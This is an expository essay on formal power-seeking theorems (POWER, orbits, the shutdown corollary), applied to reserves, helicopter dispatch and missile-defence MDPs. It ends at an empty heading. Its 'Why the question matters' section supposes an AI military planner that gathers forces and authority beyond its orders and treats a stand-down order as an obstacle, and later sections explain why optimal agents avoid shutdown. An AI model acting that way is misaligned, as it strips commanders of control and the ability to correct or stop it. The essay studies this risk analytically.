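# Power-seeking theorems and military planning

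## What are the theorems about, and what does a military planner decide?

Power-seeking theorems show that in certain decision problems, most possible goals make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. They were developed with artificial intelligence in mind, and usually describe a single agent in a small world with completely specified rules. A military commander also has to decide what to use and what to hold in reserve. But the commander works under orders that fix the purpose, and faces an enemy who is trying to make the plan fail, so it is far from obvious that the results carry over.

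Before the theorems were proved, Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These drives included self-improvement, self-protection and acquiring resources.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the claim its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. He wrote that some intermediate aims would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is the simplest example. An agent can usually do more for a future goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on its own existence. Bostrom disliked calling such aims "drives", since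 people with very different plans file tax returns to stay out of trouble without having a drive to do so. He paired this thesis with a second, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The interest in very broad ranges of goals comes from this second thesis, because if an intelligent machine could have any goal, it is useful to know what it would do regardless of its goal.

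Sceptics replied that all this projects human appetites onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to settle the matter by proof. They treat power informally as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which money increases and physical restraint reduces. They derive the tendency to seek power from the structure of the agent's surroundings, without assuming human-like motives. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, surveys the arguments and lists an earlier formal attempt, a 2015 model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, as well as several later theorems, most of which build on the framework of Turner and colleagues.

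### One decision, written out

That framework is easiest to see in a small case. A commander in a battle has one brigade in reserve. If she commits it this evening to defending a bridge, she cannot pull it out again, and the battle ends with the bridge in her hands. If she keeps it in reserve, she loses the bridge but can still choose among three other endings the next morning. The brigade can then hold the town, take the ridge or cover a withdrawal, and whichever she picks is also final.

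The example has six states: the evening, the morning after, and the four endings. In each state the commander has a set of actions. These are "commit" and "hold" in the evening, and three uses of the brigade in the morning. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. In this example each action leads to one next state with certainty, but outcomes can also be uncertain. If enemy artillery had one chance in ten of destroying the brigade overnight, holding would lead to the morning with probability 0.9 and to a seventh state, "brigade lost", with probability 0.1.

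A model of this kind is a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. How the commander got to this evening makes no difference, unless the modeller includes the relevant history in the description of the evening. The four endings are terminal states, where every action leads back to the same state.

A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in each state. The commander has six policies, because she has two choices in the evening and three in the morning. The three that begin with "commit" differ only in what she would do in the morning, a decision she never reaches if she commits. To rank the policies she needs a goal, and in an MDP the goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to each state. Turner and colleagues assign numbers only to states, so if the commander cares whether she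 loses few soldiers or half the brigade in holding the town, the model needs a separate state for each case.

The last ingredient is the discount rate, written $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 by which reward shrinks with each step of delay. Near 1, the distant future counts almost fully. The value of a policy is the sum of all the rewards it collects, each multiplied by $\gamma$ once for every step of waiting, and a policy is optimal if no other earns more. By convention the agent goes on collecting the reward of a terminal state for ever. Suppose that the evening and the morning are worth nothing in themselves. Committing the brigade then has the value

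$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,R(\text{bridge}),$$

and holding it, then using it for the town, has the value

$$\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}\,R(\text{town}).$$

The extra factor of $\gamma$ accounts for the one-night delay. Holding is therefore better exactly when $\gamma$ times the reward of the best of the three later endings exceeds the reward of the bridge. If the bridge is worth 10 and the discount rate is 0.5, the commander should wait only if one of the other endings is worth more than 20. At a rate of 0.9 the threshold drops to about 11.1, and it approaches 10 as the rate approaches 1. So a very patient commander commits the brigade this evening only if the bridge is the best of the four endings.

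Committing allows one ending, and holding allows three. The theorems use this kind of imbalance to prove a result about most reward functions, but holding is not right for every goal. A commander ordered to save the bridge, and rewarded for nothing else, should commit at once.

### What a campaign plan and a wargame contain

Military planners write campaign plans, not reward functions. A campaign is a series of linked military operations meant to reach a strategic objective within a given time and area. In the United States, the governing text is Joint Publication 5-0. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* describes it as the keystone document for joint planning, and notes that doctrine is official advice and that the commander's judgment is paramount. NATO's equivalent is *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), which took effect that June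 and describes the parts of a plan in some detail.

Planning begins from the end state, the set of conditions the commander is told to bring about and after which the operation stops. In NATO operations, the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, normally provides the end state, ideally well before any forces are committed. The objectives that lead to it descend from strategic ones to those for the military as a whole, and then to those for the commander in the theatre. Planners work out which conditions would give a marked advantage over the opponent, arrange them along "lines of operation" that each lead to an objective, and divide the operation into phases. They also estimate culmination, the point at which a force can no longer continue the operation, and try to make the enemy reach it first.

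Any plan will meet surprises, so planners prepare alternatives. A branch is an option within a phase, for use if something goes unexpectedly well or badly. A sequel is an option for what comes after the phase. Decision points tie these alternatives to events. NATO gives the example of a supply base: if the threat of ground attack has degraded the main base for more than two weeks, a second base is ready and secured, and the commander has the authority to move forces, then the staff recommends the move. This rule is a fragment of a policy, because it attaches an action to a description of the state. American doctrine applies these terms more broadly. In one edition of Joint Publication 5-0, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning*, contingency plans count as branches and sequels of the campaign plan, so even the plan for a war that may never happen is an alternative within a larger plan.

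Military doctrine resembles the theorems in favouring open options. NATO's twelve principles of joint and multinational operations include freedom of action and flexibility, and planners are to provide options that "preserve freedom of action". The resemblance is limited, however, because planners add a branch so that the commander can still achieve the original objective when circumstances change, whereas the theorems hold the world fixed and vary the goal across everything the agent might have wanted. A commander can therefore have excellent reasons to keep a reserve that have nothing to do with what most goals would favour.

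An operational pause lets a force rest and resupply, but NATO also warns that the enemy can do the same in that time, so the pause may bring no net gain or even a disadvantage. Throughout, planners are to take account of "a wilful adversary". They assess what each opponent wants and how it might respond, and they identify its most likely and its most dangerous course of action.

In a wargame, a player acts as the opponent. The game has a starting situation, forces for each side, and rules or umpires that determine the results of the players' moves, but no real troops. In NATO's seven-step planning process, wargaming is part of analyzing the courses of action, before the staff compares them and the commander chooses one. Staff wargames often end in a discussion, but games built for computers need a score, which is the closest thing in military practice to a reward function.

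### The vocabulary of games

Suppose an attacker can strike in the north or the south, and the defender has to place her brigade before she knows which. If she guesses right, she gets 1 and the attacker gets −1; if she guesses wrong, the payoffs are reversed. This is a zero-sum game, because one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss.

If the defender always chooses the north, the attacker learns to strike in the south, so the defender does better to choose by tossing a fair coin. A plan that chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities is called a mixed strategy. This one gives her an average payoff of 0 whatever the attacker does. No other plan guarantees her more, so 0 is the game's minimax value, the most a player can guarantee in a zero-sum game against the best possible opponent. If the attacker also tosses a coin, the two plans form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that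 neither player gains by changing only their own plan. Randomizing has no advantage in an MDP, because every reward function has at least one optimal policy that fixes one action for each state. Turner and colleagues therefore consider only policies of that kind.

In a general-sum game, the same outcome can benefit both sides or harm both. Wars have many outcomes of each kind. A ceasefire may leave both armies better off than another month of fighting, and an escalation that neither side wanted may ruin both.

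### Why the question matters

An AI planner is an AI system that proposes or chooses military courses of action. If the theorems apply to its decisions, the war aim it is given governs its behaviour less than one would hope. The planner would in most cases tend to gather forces, freedom of action and control beyond what its commanders intended, whether they told it to hold a bridge, relieve a city or force a negotiation. It might keep back a reserve that the front needed, or ask for authority over a neighbouring sector. An order to stand down would be an obstacle to its goal. Rewording the aim would help little, because the tendency would come from the structure of the situation and would appear under most other wordings too.

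That is a large "if", and Thorstad gives a reason for caution that applies beyond his own subject. He points out that Bostrom's thesis contains two claims, that certain things would help with many goals and that agents will in fact pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values the welfare of others and the rule of law. Similarly, an extra division would help almost any plan, but a staff can know this without taking one from a neighboring sector. Thorstad adds that it matters how much power an agent would pursue. He is arguing against the claim that AI will disempower humanity altogether, and he finds that neither the informal case nor the theorems support pursuit on that scale. A military planner could do serious damage by pursuing much less. Withholding a reserve for two days can lose a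 battle, so the tendency could matter to a commander without being anywhere near catastrophic in Thorstad's sense.

Whether there is such a tendency depends first on three assumptions. Turner and colleagues model the world as a Markov decision process (MDP), and a military campaign may not fit into one. Their theorems cover a broad range of goals, while governments go to war for a narrower set of reasons. The theorems also assume an optimal decision-maker. Turner and colleagues consider this a reasonable stand-in for a highly intelligent agent, but they left extending the theory to the policies that real systems learn for later work.

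The model also has no enemy who makes decisions. In the reserve example, artillery destroys the brigade with a fixed probability of 0.1, as a storm might. A real opponent who noticed a brigade waiting behind the lines could decide to target it, so the commander would have no fixed probability to use in her calculation.

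## What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

Turner and colleagues presented their theorems at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. They need an exact definition of an option to generalize from the reserve example's imbalance of one ending against three to a claim about goals in general, because "hold" is one action but leaves several futures open.

### Options as time spent in states

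In the theorems, an option is a whole course of events. Turner and colleagues describe it by how much time the agent spends in each state, counting later visits for less. They call this the visit distribution of a policy $\pi$ from a state $s$:

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the state the agent occupies at step $t$ and a 0 for every other state, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance. If the commander commits, she is in the evening state at step 0 and at the bridge at every later step, so the entry for the evening is 1 and the entry for the bridge is $\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. If she holds the brigade and then takes the ridge, the entries are 1 for the evening, $\gamma$ for the morning and $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$ for the ridge. The entries always add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$,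 so an option is a way of dividing a fixed total of discounted time among the states.

A policy's value is the sum of the entries in its visit distribution, each multiplied by the reward of its state. The visit distributions contain no rewards, so they stay the same when the goal changes. The commander's six policies yield only four visit distributions, one for each ending, and these are her options this evening. She has one option once she is at the bridge, and three in the morning.

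Turner and colleagues call an option dominated if no reward function makes it strictly better than all the others, and their results can ignore such options. Suppose a brigade could stay forever on either of two hills or march back and forth between them. Marching is dominated, because no reward function makes it strictly better than staying on the hill with the higher reward.

### POWER

The POWER of a state measures how well an agent could do from there, averaged over a range of goals. For each reward function $R$ one takes the optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$, the most that any policy can earn from $s$, and then averages over some distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions:

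$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and has no control over that reward. The fraction in front puts the result on the scale of reward per step. Without it, the values would usually grow without limit as $\gamma$ approached 1.

At the bridge the optimal value is $R(\text{bridge})/(1-\gamma)$. Subtracting the first reward leaves $\gamma R(\text{bridge})/(1-\gamma)$, and multiplying by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ gives $R(\text{bridge})$. For the morning, the same steps give the largest of the rewards for the town, the ridge and the withdrawal. Averaging each result over the reward distribution gives the POWER of that state, at any discount rate between 0 and 1.

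Now suppose that nobody knows the commander's goal, and draw the reward of each state independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. One draw averages 1/2. The chance that three draws all fall below $x$ is $x^3$, so the largest of three averages

$$\int_0^1 (1-x^3)\,dx=\frac{3}{4}.$$

Committing therefore leads to a state with POWER 1/2, and holding leads to one with POWER 3/4. Turner and colleagues say that one action seeks more POWER than another when it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. By that definition, holding seeks more POWER than committing. The definition compares the two actions only with each other. For a very patient commander, the evening state has POWER 4/5 because all four endings are still open, and either action leads to a state with less POWER.

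A separate calculation shows how often holding is the right choice. At a discount rate near 1 the morning hardly counts, and the commander should make for the best of the four endings. Each ending is equally likely to be the best, and three of them require her to hold, so holding is optimal with probability 3/4. At lower rates the reward of the morning itself also matters. She should then hold when

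$$(1-\gamma)\,R(\text{morning})+\gamma\max\{R(\text{town}),R(\text{ridge}),R(\text{withdrawal})\}>R(\text{bridge}),$$

which happens with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac{\gamma}{4}$. A commander who looks only one step ahead has even odds, and at a rate of 0.5 the probability is 0.625.

POWER and the probability both equal 3/4 only by coincidence in this example. If committing left the commander a choice of two endings, POWER would be 2/3 for committing and 3/4 for holding, and the probability that holding is best for a patient commander would be 3/5.

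### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

These figures depend on the uniform draws. If the only goal considered is to have the bridge, with a reward of 1 there and 0 elsewhere, the bridge has POWER 1 and the morning has POWER 0. Turner and colleagues wanted a claim that holds for any distribution, and they found one by permuting rewards. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions made by rearranging its rewards among the states. Thorstad named their framework the Orbital Markov Model after this idea.

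The goal of having only the bridge has an orbit of six members, one for each state that could carry the single reward of 1. The commander should commit if the reward is on the bridge and hold if it is on the town, the ridge or the withdrawal, so holding is better in three of these four cases. If the reward is on the evening, her choice makes no difference. If it is on the morning, she has a slight reason to hold, which vanishes as the discount rate approaches 1.

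The proportion is the same when the goal gives each ending a different value. Suppose the four endings are worth 10, 6, 4 and 1 in some order, and the commander is very patient. There are 24 ways to assign the values. Committing is best in the 6 that assign 10 to the bridge, and holding is best in the other 18.

The formal definition runs as follows. Action $a$ is optimal for most reward functions, compared with $a'$, if for every reward function $R$

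$$\#\{R'\in\text{orbit}(R): a\text{ beats }a'\}\;\ge\;\#\{R'\in\text{orbit}(R): a'\text{ beats }a\}.$$

Reward functions that make the agent indifferent are counted on neither side of the inequality. An even split satisfies it, so "most" here means at least half of the rest, which is weaker than the usual meaning. For that reason, each main result has a second part that gives an extra condition under which the opposite inequality fails. When that condition holds, at least one orbit has a strict majority for the action with more options.

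The inequality has to hold in each orbit separately, so Turner and colleagues never count all of the infinitely many reward functions. They apply the same definition to probability distributions over reward functions, so someone who is unsure of an agent's goal can permute a distribution instead of a single reward function.

Even if most reward functions give state A less POWER than state B, and most give B less than C, those that rank all three in that order may not be a majority. The two majorities need not contain the same reward functions.

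### Why swapping rewards produces a majority

The proofs work by relabelling states. A larger set of options contains a copy of a smaller one if swapping the names of certain pairs of states turns every option in the smaller set into an option in the larger. For the patient commander, only the endings count. Swapping "bridge" and "town" turns the one ending available after committing into an ending available after holding.

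Take any reward function $R$ that makes committing strictly better, and let $\phi R$ be the same function with the rewards of the bridge and the town exchanged. Write $V_c$ for the best value available after committing and $V_h$ for the best value available after holding. Then

$$V_c(\phi R)\;\le\;V_h(R)\;<\;V_c(R)\;\le\;V_h(\phi R).$$

The first inequality holds because the bridge is worth under $\phi R$ what the town was worth under $R$, and a commander who held could already go to the town. The middle inequality is the assumption that committing is better under $R$. The last holds because a commander who holds can go to the copy, the town, which is worth under $\phi R$ what the bridge was worth under $R$. Holding is therefore strictly better than committing under $\phi R$.

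The exchange never turns two different reward functions into the same one. So each reward function in the orbit that makes committing better has its own partner that makes holding better, and committing can't be better under more than half of the orbit's reward functions.

Holding is best in 18 of the 24 arrangements and committing in 6. If the bridge is worth 10, the town 4, the ridge 6 and the withdrawal 1, the commander should commit. Exchanging the values of the bridge and the town makes the town worth 10, so she should then hold. But if the ridge is worth 10, she should hold both before and after the exchange. The ridge or the withdrawal is best in 12 arrangements, which account for the whole gap between 18 and 6.

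### Keeping options open at any discount rate

Proposition 6.9 applies this argument to complete courses of events, including every intermediate step. Let $a$ be the action with more options, $a'$ the one with fewer, and $s$ the state in which the agent chooses. The basic condition is that the visit distributions available after $a$ contain a copy of those available after $a'$. The proposition then has two parts:

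- If the agent cannot get back to $s$ after taking $a'$, then for most reward functions $a$ seeks at least as much POWER as $a'$.
- If the only way from $s$ into the states that either action opens up is to take one of these two actions at $s$, or an action with identical effects, then $a$ is optimal for most reward functions, compared with $a'$.

Both parts hold at every discount rate from 0 to 1. If $a$ also offers a course of events that lies outside the copy and is uniquely best for some goal, the opposite claims fail at every rate strictly between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. Breaking the vase immediately would strictly reduce what the robot could do later, so the proposition suggests that optimal policies tend not to do so.

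The reserve example in its original form fails the copy condition. A commander who commits the reserve passes through two states (the evening and the bridge), while one who holds it passes through three (the evening, the morning and an ending). Renaming the states cannot make a two-state path match a three-state one. The direct calculation still shows that holding the reserve leads to more POWER for most reward functions, but the proposition does not guarantee that holding is optimal for most of them at every discount rate.

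Adding one state to the example makes both parts of the proposition apply, whether or not the commander is patient. Suppose the brigade needs the night to march to the bridge, which adds the state "on the march". Exchanging "on the march" with "morning", and "bridge" with "town", then turns committing into an exact copy of holding and then taking the town. The commander also cannot return to the evening and has no third action. Turner and colleagues describe the symmetries the proposition needs as "hard-to-satisfy".

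The proposition gives no ordering when neither set of options contains a copy of the other. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds the same difficulty using finite decision trees instead of endless paths through an MDP, and assigns value only to final outcomes, much as the reserve example does. It concludes that in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks the available options, so a general tendency towards power does not help to predict what the agent will do. According to the paper, predictions should be better where an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, but few brigade commanders have that chance.

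### Where patient agents end up

Theorem 6.13 compares only what agents do in the long run. It concerns agents that maximize their average reward per step over an unlimited future, which corresponds to a discount rate of exactly 1. One night on the road doesn't change that average. It depends only on the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run, which Turner and colleagues call a recurrent state distribution. If the commander commits, the force spends all of its long-run time at the bridge. A force that alternated forever between two posts would spend half its time at each.

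The theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes that the agent can reach from its present state, a larger set $D$ and a smaller set $D'$. It requires that $D$ contain a copy of $D'$, and that the outcomes in $D$ and $D'$ share no states with any other long-run outcome that could be uniquely best for some goal. The second condition ensures that swapping names between the two sets doesn't change the agent's other prospects. Under these conditions, average-optimal policies end up in $D$ rather than $D'$ for most reward functions. If $D$ also has an outcome outside the copy that is uniquely best for some goal, the opposite claim is false.

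In the reserve example, $D$ consists of the town, the ridge and the withdrawal, and $D'$ contains only the bridge. Swapping the bridge and the town gives the required copy of $D'$ within $D$. There are no outcomes outside these two sets that could violate the theorem's conditions, so the theorem applies without the extra night on the march.

Real planners discount the future, if only slightly. POWER changes continuously with the discount rate, so an action that strictly seeks POWER at a rate of 1 also does so at rates close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave the corresponding result for optimality to future work. One can calculate the answer directly in a world as small as the commander's, but the question remains open for large worlds.

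The theorem also guarantees only that holding is optimal for at least half of each orbit, whereas in the example it is optimal in three quarters of the cases. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) reports later lower bounds on the strength of the tendency, under which the share of goals that lead to power-seeking grows with the power at stake. The bounds come from a framework that *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends to agents that do not choose optimally.

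Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes the theorem's similarity requirement hard to satisfy, and a little randomness is enough to break it in the reserve example. Suppose again that enemy artillery has a one-in-ten chance of destroying the brigade overnight. Holding the brigade back to take the town then leads to the town with probability 0.9 and to "brigade lost" with probability 0.1, while the bridge is still certain. Renaming outcomes can't turn a certain outcome into a gamble, so the copy no longer exists and the theorem doesn't apply.

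Its conclusion may still be true. With uniformly distributed rewards and a patient commander, holding remains optimal with probability 0.725. But the conclusion is no longer true in every orbit. The rewards −1, −100, −10,000, −1,000,000 and −100,000,000 can be assigned to the five endings in 120 ways. Committing is better in 66 of them and holding in 54. When the stakes are this uneven, a one-in-ten chance of an outcome a hundred times worse outweighs the benefit of waiting. A commander who regards the loss of her last reserve as a catastrophe reasons the same way, and she can do so without knowing which of the other endings she would have chosen.

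### Avoiding any one final state

Corollary 6.14 is the result that bears on shutdown. It concerns an agent that maximizes average reward and can reach, from its present position, at least two states where it could stay forever. For any one of those states, the agent will end up somewhere else under most reward functions. If the agent could also settle in a third such state, the opposite claim fails. Like theorem 6.13, the corollary holds at a discount rate of 1.

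An agent can pass through a state without staying there. Turner and colleagues imagine a robot that can idle in the middle of a room. The corollary implies that average-optimal robots tend not to stay in that spot, though they may well cross it. But an agent that enters a terminal state can't leave. If the model represents shutdown as a terminal state, and the agent could settle in other states instead, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions.

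The corollary applies to other final states as well as shutdown. In the reserve example, it applies equally to the bridge, the town, the ridge and the withdrawal, since each is one of four final states. If a modeller represents the commander's end state as a terminal state, because the operation stops there, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid that state too. A reward function that describes her actual orders would be an exception. The result concerns an agent whose goal could be anything, and it becomes less informative as one learns more about the goal.

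Turner and colleagues illustrate the corollary with Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. They keep the rules of movement and discard the score. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a terminal "game over" state that shows the final position. In their example, going left kills the player immediately, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run outcomes. The corollary implies that not going left is average-optimal for most reward functions. Most of these reward functions don't resemble the game's usual score. One might reward a particular arrangement on the screen that the player can reach only by surviving long enough.

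The ghosts are part of the fixed dynamics, because the transition function includes their movements. A ghost can follow the player through the maze, because the player's position is part of the state. But it has no reward function of its own, and it moves by the same rule whatever policy the player adopts and whichever goal is being counted.

### What Turner and colleagues leave open

POWER is an average of optimal values, but it does not follow by definition that optimal agents seek POWER. An appendix to the paper gives a small counterexample. One action leads to a state from which the agent can reach three long-run outcomes, and a second leads to a state from which it can reach only two of those three. With uniform rewards and a discount rate of 1, the first state has POWER 3/4 and the second 2/3. Yet the first action is optimal with probability only 1/3, and the second with probability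 2/3, because going to the more powerful state is a detour for most goals.

Both numbers are correct, because POWER averages how much the agent can earn, while the probability of being optimal depends only on which action earns the most for each goal, not by how much. A road junction that gives access to every sector can have the highest POWER on the map and still be out of the way for a force that is needed in one of the two nearest sectors. Turner and colleagues therefore advise care in using theorem 6.13, which concerns where agents end up, not which step they take first. The inference to the first step is safe at a fork, where two actions lead to separate sets of outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other, as in the original reserve example without the artillery.

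"Most" is also a count rather than a forecast, because Turner and colleagues give every member of an orbit the same weight. They note that people may be more likely to specify some members than others, and that designers usually try to write a good reward function, though it may be hard to find one that does not reward harmful power-seeking. The proofs cannot show how closely the goals in real wars resemble an evenly weighted orbit.

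Turner and colleagues' strongest claims about the real world are conjectures. They extrapolate that, when the discount rate is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of any other agents, but no theorem in the paper establishes this. In the reserve example, the brigade only keeps or gives up choices, and the result doesn't depend on it acquiring more soldiers. They also suspect, but do not prove, that more complex environments produce stronger incentives to seek power. They ask whether a million different ways of exchanging states would guarantee a stronger tendency than a single one. They state that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI agents would seek power.

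The effect on other agents is the least developed part of the theory. Turner and colleagues cite earlier experiments with two-player games that used a different measure, empowerment, which is how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. Agents designed to minimize the human player's empowerment behaved as adversaries, while agents designed to maximize it were helpful. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand "if, when, or why" policies that seek POWER for the agent itself tend to disempower others. POWER is defined for one agent facing fixed dynamics. The calculation therefore shows that holding rather than committing raises the commander's own POWER from 1/2 to 3/4, but it does not measure the power of the enemy across the river.

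## Can a campaign be modelled as a Markov decision process?

Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to practical decisions, have modelled many military problems as MDPs. They usually model one decision that recurs throughout a campaign, such as which helicopter to send or how many missiles to fire. *Decision-Theoretic Military Operations Planning*, by Aberdeen, Thiébaux and Zhang, covers more of a staff's job. Its planner assigns resources to tasks that run at the same time, chooses between tasks with similar outcomes but different costs, and accounts for the known probability that a task will fail. Models of single decisions are easier to analyse, and two of them show what the theorems' assumptions mean in practice.

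### Helicopters and interceptors

*Analyzing the Impact of Triage Classification Errors* (Graves, Jenkins and Robbins, 2021) models the dispatch of medical helicopters in an imaginary conflict in Azerbaijan. Four helicopters serve six zones. Each is either idle or busy with a casualty from one of the zones, which gives $7^4=2{,}401$ combinations. The state also records the zone, reported priority and true priority of any waiting request. This has 55 possible values, including no request, so there are $2{,}401\times55=132{,}055$ states. When a request arrives, the dispatcher either sends an idle helicopter or passes the casualty to transport without medical staff. The reward is higher for a faster response and is weighted 10, 1 and 0.01 for the three grades of urgency. The horizon is infinite, the discount rate is 0.99, and every helicopter eventually returns to base.

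Current practice is to send the nearest available helicopter. The optimal policy differs from this in 18,945 states, and in 15,969 of these the dispatcher turns away a request that current practice would accept. For example, she keeps her last helicopter at its base if the casualty's life is not in danger. The optimal policy increases expected reward by only 1.71 per cent. The dispatcher is cautious because of the one goal she is given, not because most goals favour caution. That goal weights the most urgent casualties a thousand times as heavily as the least urgent, and an urgent call may well come before the other helicopters return. If the weights were reversed, she would send the last helicopter to the minor casualty at once.

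*An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach for Comparing Firing Solutions* (Summers, 2017) models a defender who faces repeated salvos of ballistic missiles. The state consists of the health of each defended asset, measured in quarters of full health, the number of interceptors left at each launch site, and the incoming missiles. The defender decides how many interceptors each site fires at each missile. Each site's stock falls by the number it fires, while the damage to the assets is random. The model uses costs instead of rewards, and the cost of a salvo is the value of whatever it destroys. The defender does not know how many salvos will come and gets no new interceptors. The process stops when all the assets are destroyed.

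### The fog of war

In an MDP the agent always knows the current state, but commanders often don't. Turner and colleagues leave tasks with incomplete information to future work. The standard fix is to replace the state with a belief state, which gives the probability of each possible state. If a commander thinks a bridge is as likely to be mined as clear, and a scout who is right four times in five reports that it is clear, the commander's probability that it is clear rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Her next belief depends only on her current one, her action and the next report, so the model has the Markov property again. Yost and Washburn use such a model in *The LP/POMDP Marriage* for aircraft that attack targets in stages with imperfect information.

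Whether the theorems still apply depends on what the reward is assigned to. If every belief is a state with its own reward, there can be infinitely many states, and the theorems require a finite number. Even if the beliefs are reduced to a finite set, the orbits contain strange goals, such as one that rewards the commander for being 80 per cent sure about the bridge but gives her nothing for being certain.

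It is better to keep assigning rewards to the true states. A plan that responds to reports still spends some expected amount of time in each true state, and the exchange argument behind the theorems compares plans only by these times. Most reward functions therefore still favour the larger set of options if it contains a copy of the smaller one, but the places exchanged must now also be equally easy to observe. For example, a town whose streets hide enemy guns is not a copy of a bridge in open country, even if the two match in every other way.

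In the helicopter model, poor information also weakens the case for holding a helicopter back, because a dispatcher who cannot tell the grades of urgency apart has less reason to save one for the next call. Graves and colleagues vary how often requests overstate a casualty's urgency. Without these errors, the optimal policy does 2.18 per cent better than current practice. When four in five of the casualties reported in the two higher grades belong in a lower one, the advantage falls to 1.11 per cent.

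### How many states, and how finely drawn

Military MDPs quickly become enormous. Summers counts nearly a billion states in a case with three launch sites and at most twelve interceptors at each. Bertsekas, Homer and colleagues also use approximation in *Missile Defense and Interceptor Allocation by Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, because their missile-defence problem has too many states to solve exactly. Their size makes optimal policies hard to compute, but the theorems hold for any finite number of states. Positions and fuel vary continuously, so a modeller has to round them to keep the number of states finite, which is usually acceptable.

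Deciding how finely to divide the outcomes is harder. Suppose a second modeller of the reserve example notices that the brigade could dig in permanently at any of four points around the bridge, and lists each as a separate ending. In this model, committing leads to four endings and holding leads to three. If the rewards are independent and identically distributed, committing is optimal for a patient commander with probability 4/7, so the theorem favours committing.

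Both models describe the same ground correctly. It would be reasonable to count only differences that somebody cares about, and so to ignore which side of the bridge a brigade digs in on. But the list of states would then already contain information about the goals, which the theorems were supposed not to need.

### Seasons and supplies

An MDP also requires that the same action in the same state always has the same odds of each outcome. In a real campaign, tanks may be able to cross a frozen river in January but not in April, after it thaws. Modellers usually handle this by including the date in the state, so that "at the river in January" and "at the river in April" are different states. They can include supplies in the same way, as Summers does with interceptors. This only works for changes that the modeller foresees.

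The theorems hold for the enlarged model, and including supplies can make them more useful. Suppose two equally long roads lead to two similar towns, but one road uses so much fuel that the brigade can't move on afterwards. The options along the road that uses less fuel contain a copy of the options along the other, so by proposition 6.9, saving the fuel tends to be optimal.

Dates are more awkward to include, because giving each day its own states means that holding the town on 3 March and holding it on 4 March have separate rewards, which are permuted independently to form the orbit. Many of the resulting goals reward the army for being in the town on scattered days and elsewhere on the rest. No government fights for such a goal, but each one counts as much as a sensible goal.

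### A war that ends

A modeller can apply the average-reward results (theorem 6.13 and the shutdown corollary) to a campaign by making its end a terminal state, provided the results' other conditions hold. Average reward then depends only on which terminal state the campaign reaches, so soldiers' deaths during a ninety-day campaign count only if the description of that state includes them.

A discount rate below 1 avoids this problem, and Summers gives it a military meaning. It stands for the unknown number of salvos $T$, through the relation

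$$\mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

Discounting at a rate $\gamma$ is equivalent to assuming a fixed chance $\gamma$ that each salvo is followed by another. A rate of 0.9 means ten salvos on average and a rate of 0.99 means a hundred, so a patient planner is one who expects a long war. However, the result available for rates below 1 is proposition 6.9, which requires exact copies of whole courses of events.

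The interceptor model lacks the symmetries that the proposition requires. If each interceptor has an independent 80 per cent chance of destroying an incoming missile, the missile gets through 20 per cent of the time when one interceptor is fired and 4 per cent of the time when two are. Renaming the states cannot turn an 80–20 split into a 96–4 split, so the proposition favours neither action.

Theorem 6.13 applies to this model, but its conclusion is useless to a defender. If salvos continue forever, the interceptors run out or stay in their launchers, and every asset that might be hit is eventually destroyed. If the model keeps running after that and still counts unspent interceptors, the long-run outcomes differ only in how many are left. A site that starts with twelve can finish with any number from zero to twelve, but once it fires one it can no longer finish with twelve. Holding fire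 keeps all thirteen outcomes available, so it is average-optimal for every reward function, even though it leaves the cities undefended.

Summers penalizes the defender for damage as it occurs, and gets more sensible results. The policies that Summers's algorithms found did better than firing one interceptor at every missile in short conflicts with sophisticated attacking missiles, but worse in long conflicts with less sophisticated ones. Since these policies were approximations, the comparison does not show what the best policy is.

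Average reward causes the opposite difficulty with helicopters. Every helicopter returns to base, so the dispatcher can always return to an earlier situation. All states therefore have the same POWER at a discount rate of 1, and keeping the last helicopter seeks no more POWER than sending it. In *A Markov Decision Process Model for the Optimal Dispatch*, Keneally (2014) maximises steady-state utility, a criterion close to average reward, for a similar problem. Average reward is natural for a service that runs indefinitely, but the theorems are most informative when a decision is irreversible.

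### Irregular ground and unequal forces

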